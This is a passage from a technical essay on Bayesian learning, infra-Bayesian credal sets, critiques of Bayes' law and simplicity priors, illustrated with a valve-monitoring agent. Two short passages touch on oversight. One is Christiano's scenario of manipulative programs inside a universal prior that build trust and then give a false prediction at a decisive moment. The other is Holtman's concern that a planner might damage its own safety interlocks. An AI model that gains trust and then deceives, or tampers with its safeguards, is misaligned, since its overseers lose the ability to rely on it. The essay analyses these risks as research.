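The natural way to update a credal set is to condition every distribution in it. If the valve agent sees a spill, its probability range for "faulty" moves from 0.1–0.4 to 0.36–0.77. However, an agent that updates this way and chooses by the worst case can end up with a sure loss.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a sealed envelope contains a note with the word "heads" or "tails". The agent knows that the note has no connection with the toss, but has no idea how the writer chose the word, so its credal set allows every probability y from 0 to 1 that the note says "heads". Every distribution in the set gives the coin a probability of one half of landing heads, so the agent is willing to pay 0.40 for a bet that pays 1 if it did. Then someone who has seen both announces that the coin and the note match. The probability that the coin landed heads is now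 y, which could be 0. In that worst case the bet is worthless, so the agent will sell it for 0.01. If the announcement had been that they differ, the probability would have been 1 − y, which could also be 0, so the agent would have sold at the same price and lost 0.39 either way.

Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by remembering more. When the agent learns that the coin and the note match, it doesn't rescale each distribution so that the remaining probabilities add up to 1. It keeps the original probabilities, and it adds the payoff that its plan would have earned in the cases that didn't happen. Suppose the plan was to keep the bet after either announcement. The probability of a match with heads is y/2, and the probability of a mismatch with heads is (1 − y)/2. The value of keeping the bet is then

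y/2 + (1 − y)/2 = 1/2

for every y. Selling after a match would be worth 0.005 + (1 − y)/2, which falls to 0.005 when y is 1. The agent keeps the bet, as it planned. A final rescaling puts the values back on their usual scale without changing which action is best.

If the set contains only one distribution, the added payoff is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rule then agrees with ordinary conditioning, so Bayesian learning is a special case of infra-Bayesian learning. With larger sets, the agent's choice can depend on what it would have earned in circumstances it knows did not arise. Some people will find that irrational in itself. The example shows what goes wrong when an agent ignores those circumstances but still chooses by the worst case.

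### What the worst case guarantees

The decision rule's basic guarantee is that if the true environment is one of the distributions in the credal set, the agent's expected payoff can't be lower than the worst case it calculated. The agent doesn't need to know which distribution is true or give it any particular probability.

A hypothesis that fits only partly can still be useful in this way. Suppose an agent may bet 1 at even odds on each toss of the coin whose even tosses always land heads. It bets heads on the even tosses and skips the odd ones. Over a hundred tosses it wins 50, however the odd tosses land. The agent's hypothesis leaves out the odd tosses, but the guarantee holds because everything the hypothesis does specify is true.

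A learning agent starts with several credal sets as hypotheses and doesn't know which one the environment fits. For example, it might consider both "even tosses land heads" and "even tosses land tails", with the odd tosses open in either case. One even toss shows the agent which hypothesis is right, and from then on it can win every even toss. In general, the aim is for the agent's average payoff to approach the best worst-case payoff for whichever credal set the true environment fits. A set of hypotheses that allows this is called learnable. *An Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* discusses this property. Some sets of hypotheses are not learnable, because if one wrong action does permanent harm and nothing warns the agent beforehand, no method of learning can make up for the mistake.

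Infra-Bayesianism still needs a weaker form of realizability. The true environment no longer has to match a complete description on the list, but it must fit at least one of the partial descriptions. If the even tosses land heads only nine times in ten, the environment doesn't fit the partial description that requires heads every time, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Caution, arbitrary limits and refused gains

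The most common objection is that planning for the worst makes an agent too timid. Ingrid refuses to play even if Omega is choosing its questions by tossing a coin, and she then gives up an expected 0.05 per round forever. The valve agent calls a technician even though opening the valve is the better choice across most of its range. In a larger world, if an agent's credal set included some disaster for every action, the worst cases would all be equally bad and the agent would have no basis for choosing.

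Defenders can reply that the worst case covers only the distributions in the set, and that evidence and background knowledge can shrink the set. But a hypothesis can show that opening a valve is acceptable only if it excludes every distribution in which opening the valve ends badly. Excluding them all may take almost as much detailed knowledge as writing the complete descriptions that infra-Bayesians wanted to avoid.

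The limits of the set are also hard to justify. Someone who doubts that "faulty" has a probability of exactly 0.2 may doubt just as much that the range ends at exactly 0.4. The exact limit can matter, because in the valve example the agent opens the valve if the top of its range is 0.33 but calls the technician if it is 0.34. A decision based on a single prior has a similar threshold, but a range gives the agent two questionable numbers to defend instead of one.

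An agent that claims to know nothing about a valve might use the widest possible range, letting the probability of "faulty" be anything from 0 to 1, but then it can't learn about the valve from a spill. Conditioning never moves a probability away from 0 or 1, and the values in between still fill the whole interval, so the range stays the same. Walley's solution allows priors with any average but limits how much weight each one has relative to the data. His range for the probability that the next valve is faulty starts at 0 to 1 and narrows to 0.6 to 0.8 after three valves out of four are faulty, the same as Wang's. The limit on weight corresponds to Wang's constant k, and somebody still has to choose it.

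In his 2005 exchange with Goertzel, Yudkowsky raised a different objection, about an agent that gives each statement a lower and an upper price, buys bets only below the lower price and sells them only above the upper one. He granted that nobody can make a Dutch book against this agent as long as every range contains the exact Bayesian value. But he pointed out that the agent can be offered a set of bets that it will refuse one by one, even though taking them all would guarantee it a profit.

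The valve agent, for example, has a range of 0.1 to 0.4 for "faulty", and therefore 0.6 to 0.9 for "sound". Someone offers it a promise that pays 1 if the valve is faulty, for 0.30, and another that pays 1 if the valve is sound, for 0.65. Each price is above the lower end of the matching range, so the agent refuses both, even though the two promises together cost 0.95 and are certain to pay 1.

The agent misses the certain gain because it considers the offers separately. If it sees both at once and uses the whole credal set, it buys the pair, which is worth 1 under every distribution. The problem remains when the offers arrive at different times and the agent can't foresee the second. An agent with exact probabilities would do better in one respect, because its values for the two promises add up to 1, so at least one must exceed the price and the agent would buy it. With a prior of 0.2 on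 "faulty", it would buy the promise on "sound" at 0.65 but refuse the promise on "faulty" at 0.30. It would also miss the certain gain, but it would have a bet that looks favourable by its own prior.

The value of that favourable bet depends on the prior. Yudkowsky described the refused gains as what the agent gives up to save computing power, which makes sense if the agent's ranges are rough approximations to a correct Bayesian answer. Infra-Bayesians use ranges for cases where the agent has no adequate list of hypotheses for calculating such an answer. The learner with the two-hypothesis coin could calculate the exact Bayesian value at every toss, but after a surplus of six heads it would have paid up to 0.749 for a promise worth 0.50.

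## The case that Bayes' law by itself requires very little

The learner with two hypotheses about a fair coin followed Bayes' law at every toss and still predicted badly. Pragmatists conclude that we should judge a learner by its predictions and treat Bayes' law as an optional requirement. Holtman's definition of a reasonable learner follows this approach, since it requires only that the predictor L be close enough to the real environment S. A pragmatist can accept that Bayes' law is true and useful, but still hold that obeying it is little evidence that a learner is any good, because learners that behave in almost any way can obey it.

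Davis made this case in 2013. He agrees that probabilistic models have been useful in AI, but credits this to experience rather than to the theorems. He also grants that applying the standard rules to a well-grounded probabilistic model will generally work better than manipulating its numbers in some other way. If another method does better, the model probably has a fault worth looking for. But he denies that the theorems help anyone find a good model or show that non-probabilistic methods are a waste of time.

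### Sixty-four free numbers

Suppose an agent cares about a conclusion X and may learn any of six pieces of evidence. There are 2^6 = 64 possible collections of evidence, counting the empty one, and the agent has a probability for X given each. Davis points out that these probabilities can be any 64 numbers between 0 and 1 and still be consistent with the axioms of probability.

An example with two pieces of evidence shows why. Suppose the valve agent gives "faulty" a probability of 0.2 at first, 0.9 if it learns only that the valve spilled or only that the valve rattled, and 0.1 if it learns both. The following probabilities produce these numbers, even though the numbers look erratic.

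| What happens at an opening | Probability | Probability of "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| spill and rattle | 0.01 | 0.100 |
| spill, no rattle | 0.09 | 0.989 |
| rattle, no spill | 0.09 | 0.989 |
| neither | 0.81 | 0.026 |

The probability of "faulty" given a spill is an average over openings with and without a rattle. Spills and rattles seldom occur together, so openings with both hardly affect this average, and the agent can give "faulty" almost any probability in that case. The same method works for six pieces of evidence if each larger set is much rarer than the smaller ones. The only exceptions are probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which further evidence can't change.

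The number of free values is also a practical problem, as it was for the plant with fifty valves. A model of k statements can have up to 2^k − 1 free values, which is 127 for X and its six pieces of evidence. Davis says a useful model needs far fewer, usually a small multiple of k and at most a multiple of k². The theorems show that some probabilistic model exists, but they give no reason to expect one that small.

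He illustrates this with a job interview that includes a ten-question exam. The pass mark is 5, and the employer hires 90 per cent of those who pass and rejects 90 per cent of those who fail. Alice writes a program that predicts an offer for anyone who scores 5 or more, and it is right 90 per cent of the time. Bob builds a standard probabilistic network with 1,024 adjustable numbers, which needs about a million examples to train. Carol adds hidden variables and reduces this to 84 numbers, but her network is harder to train. Doug's probabilistic model consists of Alice's rule and the statement that it holds with probability 0.9. It predicts as well as Alice's program, but only because it contains her rule. The example leaves out how Alice discovered the rule, which is the part of the problem a learner has to solve.

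### Priests and babies

Davis's longest example is an imaginary experiment in which a psychologist finds people who don't know that all Roman Catholic priests are men. The psychologist tells them that there are about 400,000 priests and shows them photographs of priests, all male. After each photograph, the participants say how probable they think it is that every priest is male.

One plausible prior concerns the fraction of priests who are male. It gives probability p to a fraction of exactly 1, the same p to a fraction of exactly 0, and spreads the remaining 1 − 2p evenly over everything in between. After k photographs of men, Bayes' law puts the probability that all priests are male at approximately

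p(k + 1) / (1 + (k − 1)p)

If p is 0.1, this probability rises to 0.2 after one photograph, 0.33 after three and 0.6 after eleven. Davis finds this slow compared with how people generalise, but broadly sensible. The inference works because the prior gives special weight to the fraction 1. Under a prior spread evenly over all fractions, even a thousand photographs would raise the probability to only 0.0025, because a thousand men in a row would also be likely if a few dozen priests were women.

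Another prior treats each priest as male or female with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. A photograph of one priest then gives no information about the sex of any other. After k photographs of male priests, the probability that all priests are male is 1/2 raised to the power 400,000 − k, which is still below one in a thousand when only ten priests are left to see. A learner with this prior can't generalise from a sample, so it has to see almost every priest before it can be confident that all are male.

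This stops seeming absurd when the question is whether all the babies born in Brazil last year were boys, because the independent prior is then right, or nearly so. Someone who sees photograph after photograph of Brazilian boys should suspect that the experimenter is choosing boys. A viewer who initially gives this a one-in-a-thousand chance should raise it to about 0.67 after eleven boys and to 0.999 after twenty.

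Both priors are coherent, and a learner can condition perfectly with either. Nobody could make a Dutch book against a person who used the priests' prior for babies. Yet Davis considers this person far more irrational than the subjects who, in an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, thought a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Cox's theorem rules out only the mistake about the bank teller. Maximum entropy, a principle that picks the most evenly spread probabilities that fit the known facts, doesn't help either, because it gives the independent prior for both priests and babies if a theorist applies it to each person's sex separately.

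A Bayesian can give both priors some weight and update those weights on the data. Davis objects that a theorist would construct this mixture only after seeing the problem, and that it gives the most complicated model to the learner who knows least. Equal weights would also give a bad answer in the imagined case. If the viewer trusted that the sample was random, eleven boys would favour the priests' prior by about 341 to 1, and the viewer would give "all the babies were boys" a probability of about 0.6. To avoid this, the viewer must already be nearly certain that the sexes of babies are independent. A learner could become that certain by conditioning on earlier birth records, but only if its original prior allowed for independence.

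Davis admits that he first considered what a sensible person would answer, then designed priors to produce those answers, and he suspects that other theorists do the same. If so, the priors may be a fiction that explains nothing about how people think. This is a serious problem for psychology but less of one for engineering, because a machine can use a prior designed to give sensible answers.

### Explaining an odd set of answers

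Suppose a subject in the priest experiment answers 0.1 before any photographs, 0.9 after one, 0.9 after two, and 0.1 after three or more. All the photographs show men, so the final drop seems senseless. Davis derives these answers from Bayes' law by supposing that the subject learns from the number of photographs and ignores what they show. The subject starts with these expectations:

| Photographs the experimenter will show | Probability if all priests are male | Probability if not |
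|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.9877 |
| exactly one | 0 | 0 |
| exactly two | 0.9877 | 0 |
| more than two | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |

The first photograph rules out "none", which the subject had expected if some priests were women, so the odds that all priests are male rise from 1:9 to 9:1. The second photograph doesn't change the odds, because the subject had never expected "exactly one". The third rules out "exactly two", which the subject had expected if all priests were male, and the odds return to 1:9.

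Davis agrees that this explains nothing, because a theorist who can choose such numbers freely can fit almost any answers. But he argues that Cox's theorem gives no reason to reject it.

But by these numbers, the chance of ever seeing a third photograph was only 0.0123, so a Bayesian whose expectations were accurate would rarely give this set of answers. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* develops this idea into a statistical test. The test measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as the probability multiplied by one minus itself. The martingale property implies that a Bayesian's movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. The odd subject's movement is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, while the uncertainty is 0.09 at both the start and the end. A Bayesian who starts at 0.1 expects a total movement of at most 0.09. One such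 subject might be unlucky, but many would show that they were not Bayesians or that they badly misjudged the experimenter.

### Rewriting other rules as Bayes' law

Economists have proved general results of this kind about when an observer can rule out that an agent follows Bayes' law. The observer sees the agent's probabilities change but doesn't know how likely the agent thought each signal was.

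Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, assume a finite set of states, a prior that gives each state a positive probability, and a finite set of messages. Some messages may be vague, such as an AI system's report that 80 per cent of similar patients improved, but for every event the set must include a message that the event has certainly happened. An updating rule assigns new probabilities to the states after each message. It is minimally responsive if the message that an event has happened never lowers the probability of a state in that event and lowers the probability of every state outside it. Dominiak and colleagues prove that every minimally responsive rule agrees with Bayes' law for some choice of how probable each message is in each state.

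Their proof depends on averages. A rule has a Bayesian form exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors, with a positive weight on every message. If a message has weight w, its probability in state s must be

P(message | s) = w × (new probability of s) / (prior probability of s)

For each state, these probabilities add up to 1 across the messages, because the weighted posteriors add up to the prior. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the equivalent fact that any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can come from some signal.

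Even the agent that lost money to a bettor because of how it planned to update can pass this test. It planned to raise its probability that the valve was faulty from 0.2 to 0.40 after a spill and lower it to 0.122 otherwise. An observer who doesn't know how often the agent expects each kind of valve to spill could mistake it for a Bayesian who thinks that faulty valves spill 56 per cent of the time and sound ones 21 per cent. Such a Bayesian would give a spill a probability of 0.28, and the weighted average of the two planned probabilities would equal the starting one: 0.28 × 0.40 + 0.72 × 0.122 = 0.2.

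An agent seems harder to defend if it becomes more confident of a fault whatever happens, moving to 0.40 after a spill and 0.30 after a clean opening. In *Weighting Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) found that people in experiments frequently make this kind of mistake when several explanations of the data compete, which they say violates a core property of Bayesian updating. Yet even this agent may be a Bayesian with false expectations. It might have thought there was a 37 per cent chance of receiving a certificate that proved the valve sound, when no certificate ever comes.

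Molavi shows in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* that, when an agent's expectations may be false, its observed beliefs are consistent with Bayes' law if and only if the average posterior is "uniformly absolutely continuous" with respect to the prior. For a finite set of states, this means only that the average posterior gives no probability to any state that the prior ruled out. Molavi (2025) adds in *Misspecified Bayesianism* that the condition does exclude some behaviour when the possible values have no upper limit. The agent's posteriors then can't have heavier tails than its prior, which roughly means that they can't give far more probability to extreme values.

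### Virtual Bayesians

*Euclidean Properties of Bayesian Updating* (Chauvin, 2021) extends the idea to beliefs that aren't numbers. A woman thinks the risk of her house flooding is "small". After a month of heavy rain, she thinks there is "some risk". After half a year with little rain, she thinks the risk is "small" again, and after a near-flood she thinks "the risk is real". If we relabel these beliefs as probabilities of 1, 3 and 8 per cent, we can choose rainfall probabilities that make every change agree with Bayes' law. Chauvin calls such a person a virtual Bayesian.

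In his framework, a learning rule consists of a set of beliefs and a set of "arguments", each of which takes any belief to another belief or leaves it unchanged. Combining two arguments always gives another argument in the set. A rule is a virtual Bayesian if and only if it meets six conditions:

- The beliefs and the arguments are both countably infinite, so that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.
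- There is a starting belief from which exactly one argument leads to each belief.
- At least two arguments that change beliefs are so different that no number of repetitions of one has the same effect as any number of repetitions of the other.
- No argument takes two different beliefs to the same belief.
- The order of the arguments makes no difference.
- Repeating an argument never has the same effect as giving it once, unless it has no effect at all.

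These conditions describe Bayesians who see independent signals of a fixed kind, each possible in every state. They also cover lists of pros and cons, and a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a player adds each reward to a running score for the action that earned it. The agent that multiplies its odds by the square root of the Bayesian factor is another virtual Bayesian, because squaring its odds turns its rule into Bayes' law. But a bettor can still exploit it, because it bets at its own odds, not the squared ones.

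Other familiar methods fail the conditions. A man who calls the flood risk "high" after any rainy month and "low" after any dry one isn't a virtual Bayesian, because a second rainy month has no further effect. Someone who averages each new opinion with the old one at fixed weights reaches different conclusions depending on the order in which the opinions arrive. Chauvin also notes that no rule with a finite number of beliefs can meet the last condition. Taken literally, this excludes every real computer, even one that runs Bayes' law, because rounding eventually stops a repeated signal from changing the stored number.

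### What the law still forbids

Bayesians can reply that in all these results someone chooses the agent's expectations after seeing its behaviour. Molavi observes that earlier papers that found testable content in Bayes' law relied on extra restrictions on what the agent may believe. Shmaya and Yariv's *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (2016) shows how an experiment can supply such restrictions. Any behaviour is consistent with Bayes' law if subjects may interpret the experiment however they like, but behaviour can conflict with it if the design limits what they can reasonably suppose, for instance by generating the information during the experiment.

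An engineer can restrict a machine's expectations much more tightly. Once the designer writes 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 into the valve agent, Bayes' law permits only one probability of "faulty" after a spill, 0.556. If nobody wrote down a machine's expectations, an engineer may still be able to get forecasts from it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes work by Bohren and Hauser that compares people's beliefs with their forecasts of what they will later believe. An engineer could run a similar test on a copy of a program before giving it the data.

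This answers the objection that Bayes' law permits everything, but it makes what a learner concludes depend mostly on the prior. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) points out that the choice of prior matters less if learners with different priors soon agree. With p = 0.1 and p = 0.3, the priests' prior gives 0.6 and 0.9 after eleven photographs, but 0.992 and 0.999 after a thousand. Even then, a learner with the independent prior would be practically certain that some priests were women. The paper also cites a result by Diaconis and David Freedman that even very natural priors can keep a Bayesian learner from ever finding the truth.

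Some behaviour breaks Bayes' law whatever the agent expects, such as moving away from a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested this with 377 people in the United States. Participants looked at photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person pictured was over 21. They could revise their answers after an AI system recommended "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". Those who had given extreme answers often changed them a lot when the AI system contradicted them, though some people who answer 0 may mean only "very unlikely".

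Cripps (2018) shows that adding one condition to a much looser requirement gives Bayes' law. He calls updating divisible if learning two signals together leads to the same beliefs as learning one and then the other. The square-root agent's updating is divisible. Cripps proves that updating which is both divisible and has the martingale property must be Bayesian. The square-root agent lacks the martingale property, since it now gives "faulty" a probability of 0.2 but expects to give it about 0.193 after the next opening.

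Breaking Bayes' law can also hurt an agent, depending on how the agent breaks it. According to *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024), someone who sets the terms of an agent's choices can exploit it without limit if any signal moves the agent's belief above the highest Bayesian posterior or below the lowest. For the valve agent, those limits are 0.556 and 0.122. Agents whose beliefs move in the right direction but not far enough do much better.

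A pragmatist has more reason to worry about a result in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), because it concerns how well agents perform. If one source of data provides everything another does and more, a Bayesian with accurate expectations never does worse, on average, with the more informative source. For almost every rule that systematically distorts the Bayesian answer, there is some pair of such sources where the agent does better with the less informative one. The exception is a kind of aversion to extreme beliefs when there are only two states. But a Bayesian whose expectations are false, like the learner with the fair coin, can also do worse with the more informative source.

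### Choosing by performance

Bayesian statisticians often accept part of the pragmatic view. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) says that models are always false and recommends checking Bayesian models with non-Bayesian methods. On this view, Bayes' law is useful within a model, but people need other reasons to keep or replace the model.

*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) goes further and changes the rule for learning:

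new probability of h ∝ e^(−loss of h on the data) × prior probability of h

The designer chooses a loss that measures the errors that matter for the task. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the learner follows Bayes' law. With a different loss, the learner can concentrate on predicting spills, for example, without a correct model of everything else its sensors record. The work reports Jiang and Tanner's claim that such a learner can outperform a Bayesian one when the model is wrong.

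The computer scientist Yann LeCun has urged researchers to abandon probabilistic models in favour of energy-based ones. An energy-based model assigns a number, called an energy, to each pairing of a situation and a possible result. The energy is low if the two fit together well. Unlike probabilities, energies needn't add up to 1. This is a great advantage for a machine that predicts video, because turning its energies into probabilities would require an infeasible sum over every possible video. His objection to probabilistic models is about computation, so it doesn't conflict with Cox's theorem.

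But an agent that takes risks may need the probabilities. In the earlier choice between opening the valve and calling a technician, opening it is better only if the chance of a spill is below about 0.23, so ranking "no spill" above "spill" isn't enough. With only two results, a designer can easily convert energies into probabilities, but must still check that the probabilities are accurate.

In the experiment with faces, Kovach and colleagues compared several rules by fitting them to part of the data and using them to predict the rest. One simple rule leaves an answer unchanged if the recommendation already agrees with it, and otherwise moves it part of the way towards one half. This rule, with one adjustable number, captured 91 per cent of the predictable variation in the answers, while a loosened version of Bayes' law with three adjustable numbers captured 42 per cent. The Bayesian version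 did better on individuals, and was the best of three rules for 38 per cent of them. These figures measure how well each rule predicts people's answers, so they don't show that people would judge ages less accurately if they followed Bayes' law.

To test whether Bayes' law is worth requiring of machines, researchers would have to compare how accurately learners predict. They could give several learners the same observations and computing time, and keep those with equal benchmark scores. They would then measure how far each learner's probability updates depart from what conditioning would give, based on expectations it stated in advance. Next, they would test the learners on cases the benchmark left out, such as rare sensor readings, untried actions and worn equipment. If the learners closest to Bayes' law made fewer serious errors there, the law would be worth requiring even of learners that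 already predict well; if they did no better, the pragmatists would be right to treat it as optional. The experiment would also have to vary how accurate the learners' assumptions were, since that determined how well Bayes' law worked in Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions.

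## Which further constraints on learning can be justified

Obeying Bayes' law is weak evidence that a learner predicts well, so a designer who wants more assurance than a benchmark can give must look for other requirements. A requirement is useful if it excludes bad learners that would pass the benchmark and the designer can justify it without already knowing what the environment is like. But it also uses up data or computing time, or excludes learners that would have done well.

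### Preferring simple hypotheses

Suppose a valve has opened 100 times and has spilled exactly when a nearby pump was running. Three hypotheses fit this record perfectly: a lookup table of the 100 outcomes, like the one Holtman describes; the rule "it spills when the pump is running"; and the rule "it spills when the pump is running, but never after the hundredth opening". The table has no entry for opening 101, and if the pump is running, the two rules make different predictions for it. Nothing in the record shows which hypothesis is correct. Conditioning on the record doesn't help, because all three hypotheses give it a probability of 1, so the ratios between their probabilities remain the same as in the prior.

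Engineers usually add a preference for simplicity. Holtman notes that they describe it as Occam's law, as avoiding overfitting (mistaking accidents in the data for regularities), as storing as much predictive information as possible in limited space, or as using Solomonoff's universal prior. Solomonoff's prior is the most exact of these. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed treating each hypothesis as a computer program that produces predictions, and halving its prior weight for every extra bit of length, so that a program of k bits gets a weight of 2^−k. If the pump rule takes 20 bits and the table needs 100, the rule starts with 2^80 times the table's weight, or more than 10^24 times. If the exception after the hundredth opening takes another 15 bits to write, the second rule's weight is divided by 32,768.

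Solomonoff's learner predicts with the weighted average of all the programs, and it conditions as observations arrive. Any average of this kind, called a mixture, comes with a guarantee. The guarantee uses log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what then happened. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.6. Let w be the prior weight of a hypothesis h, and let x be the whole record. The mixture's probability for x is a sum in which w × P_h(x) is one of the terms, and no term is negative, so

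P_mixture(x) ≥ w × P_h(x)

Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of h + ln(1/w)

For a 20-bit program, w is 2^−20 and ln(1/w) is 13.9, so the mixture never falls more than 13.9 behind that program, however long the record is and whatever it contains. The guarantee holds even when realizability fails, because the program doesn't have to be true. If the learner that considered only two false biases had also given the fair coin a weight of only 2^−20, it would have recovered after roughly a hundred tosses.

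This is a good reason to include many hypotheses, but a weaker reason to favour short ones. The inequality holds for any set of weights. Short programs can get large weights because there are few of them, but there are too many million-bit programs to give each a large weight, since the weights can't sum to more than one. If the best predictor of a plant takes a million bits to write, the allowance is 693,000, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful on any record the plant will produce. The argument therefore supports favouring short programs only if we assume that some fairly short program predicts well. A single event can also use up the whole allowance. A learner loses 13.9 when something happens to which it gave a chance of one in a million, and that event might be the overflow the designer most wanted to avoid.

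No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior, because no general method can tell which programs will ever produce an output. The prior also depends on the programming language. A program in one language will run in another if a translator precedes it, so changing languages adds at most the translator's length to the program. A translator of 1,000 bits adds up to 693 to the allowance, which is negligible over an endless record but could cover every prediction in an agent's first year. For an agent that acts, the wrong language can do permanent harm. In 2015 the computer scientists Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed languages that make AIXI expect a terrible result if it ever departs from some fixed way of behaving. If that behaviour brings tolerable reward, AIXI never tries anything else, and so never discovers that its expectation is false.

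The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a stranger worry in 2016. A short program can describe the physics of a whole universe, and intelligent beings might evolve inside it. They might work out that somebody elsewhere predicts with the universal prior, and take control of the part of their universe that the program outputs as its predictions. They would match the real observations for years to keep the program's weight high, then make a false prediction when it would change an important decision. A program that predicts correctly by describing our universe must also specify which of the countless data streams in it to predict. The beings' program might need fewer bits for this, because they can concentrate on the streams that matter for big decisions, and that would give it an advantage.

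The reply that a program loses its weight when it makes a false prediction doesn't address the harm that prediction can cause. Suppose the manipulators' program is ten bits shorter than the honest one, and the two have predicted equally well so far. The manipulators' program then has 1,024 times the weight. If it predicts with certainty that a valve won't spill, and the valve does, the tank overflows, even though the program permanently loses all its weight and the mixture's loss of about 6.9 is within the guarantee.

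Another reply is that simulating a universe takes far more computation than any real learner has. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002 penalises programs for running time as well as length, so it would give programs that simulate universes almost no weight. It would also penalise harmless programs that model physics in detail. Sceptics also doubt that the manipulators could guess which language a distant predictor uses and still match its observations as well as a harmless program does. Nobody can test any of this directly. The worry is weak for a learner with a short list of valve models that an engineer can read. It is stronger for a learner that searches an enormous space of programs nobody inspects, because a program's record of accuracy doesn't show why it has been accurate.

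### Responding to actions

A simple and accurate predictor may still be useless for planning. Suppose an agent always opens a valve when a tank is low, and never at other times. One model predicts that the tank will fill when the valve opens, and another predicts that it will fill after a low reading. Both are simple and fit the whole record, but an agent that plans with the second will conclude that the tank will fill even if the valve stays shut.

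Holtman describes a subtler failure of the same kind. A capable learner may build a model of the agent's hardware, either by observing it or by reading its design documents on the internet. The predictor could then calculate what the modelled hardware would do and move the predicted valve accordingly, without using its action input a. Such a predictor fits the record because the real hardware chose all the past actions, but its predictions are wrong when the planner evaluates an action that the hardware would not have chosen.

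Holtman's definition of a reasonable learner excludes both failures because it requires L to be close to S for every combination of state and action, including those missing from the record.

Bayes' law doesn't determine what an agent should expect from an action it is certain it won't take. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, which in this case is 0/0. Bayesian designers usually avoid the problem by writing each hypothesis as a function that takes the action as an input, as in AIXI, so the agent needs no probabilities for its own choices. This is an addition to Bayes' law that is consistent with it. However, the agent's hypotheses can still include some that ignore the input, and an agent that never varies its behaviour will never collect the evidence against them.

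A small amount of random behaviour is enough to collect this evidence. If the agent chooses at random in 5 per cent of 1,000 steps, about 25 of those choices will differ from its usual one. Suppose the first predictor assigns a probability of 0.99 to the result of each of these 25 steps, and the second assigns 0.01. After just five of them, the evidence favours the first predictor by more than nine billion to one.

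In a real plant, a random action may cause an accident. Holtman lists unsafe exploration among the ways an agent could damage its own safety interlocks, and he proposes switching off fully random actions whenever sensors detect an intrusion near the agent's computer. Designers can learn about dangerous actions from a simulator, or assume that similar actions have similar results. Either way, they depend on knowledge that isn't in the record.

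Requiring a planner to treat its actions as free inputs has a less obvious drawback: the planner then acts as if those inputs would keep arriving whatever happened to the hardware that computes them. Holtman points out that such a planner would be mostly indifferent to the circuits between its sensor inputs and its action outputs, and might wreck them while pursuing something else. He proposes guarding the hardware with sensors and penalising any detected intrusion, for instance by 200 times the most the agent could gain. An intrusion with a 1 per cent chance of detection then carries an expected penalty of twice that maximum gain. The requirement is still worth having, because a planner can't compare actions without it, but the designer must also solve this extra problem.

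### Convergence to the truth

Many Bayesians regard convergence to the truth as a welcome result of having a good prior. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, instead starts with requirements on posteriors, such as convergence, and uses conditioning to work out which priors can produce posteriors that meet them. He compares conditioning to a seesaw because restricting priors restricts posteriors, and vice versa.

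In Lin's simplest example, a learner has to judge whether all ravens are black, on the assumption that a raven of another colour would eventually turn up if there were any. Lin requires that the learner's probability for the true answer approach 1 as observations accumulate. Consider two learners that both start by giving "all ravens are black" a probability of 0.1. Learner A divides the other 0.9 among the places where the first exception could appear, giving 0.45 to the first raven, 0.225 to the second, and so on, halving each time. Learner B gives each place half as much as A does. It still gives 0.9 to "there is an exception somewhere", although its probabilities for the separate places add up to only 0.45.

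| Black ravens seen in a row | Learner A: probability that all are black | Learner B: probability that all are black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.129 |
| 5 | 0.780 | 0.177 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.182 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.182 |

Learner B conditions correctly but never gets past 0.182. De Finetti would have considered it coherent, because he required probabilities to add up only over finite lists. Philosophers have long disputed the stricter rule, countable additivity, which requires them to add up over infinite lists too. Lin derives countable additivity for this problem from the requirement that the learner converge.

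He also discusses a weaker requirement that the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970. Every hypothesis under serious consideration must be able to reach a probability above one half on some possible evidence. Requiring instead that every possibility have a prior above zero would forbid even the prior behind Laplace's rule, which spreads probability evenly over a coin's biases and so gives each exact bias zero.

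Lin's most important example concerns fitting a curve to noisy points without assuming that it is a straight line or has any other particular shape. Model k divides the range of inputs into 2^k equal parts and contains the curves that are flat within each part and can jump between parts. Model 0 contains only flat lines, while curves in model 10 can have up to 1,024 separate levels. In 1998 Diaconis and Freedman studied priors that are countably additive and spread over the whole of each model. They proved that the posterior is guaranteed to concentrate around the true curve, whichever curve that is, only if the weights of the models fall faster than 1/k!, which runs 1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and so on. Halving the weight at each step therefore doesn't favour simple models strongly enough to guarantee this. Diaconis and Freedman proved a similar result for classification, which means sorting items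 such as images into categories.

On Lin's account, this gives Bayesians a reason for Occam's razor that they otherwise lack, since subjective Bayesians permit any weights and objective Bayesians favour weights that are as even as possible. This reason has a gap, because the result restricts only how the weights behave as k grows without limit. A prior that gives the first 10^100 models equal weight and then falls steeply satisfies the condition as Lin states it, but no real learner would ever reach the steep part.

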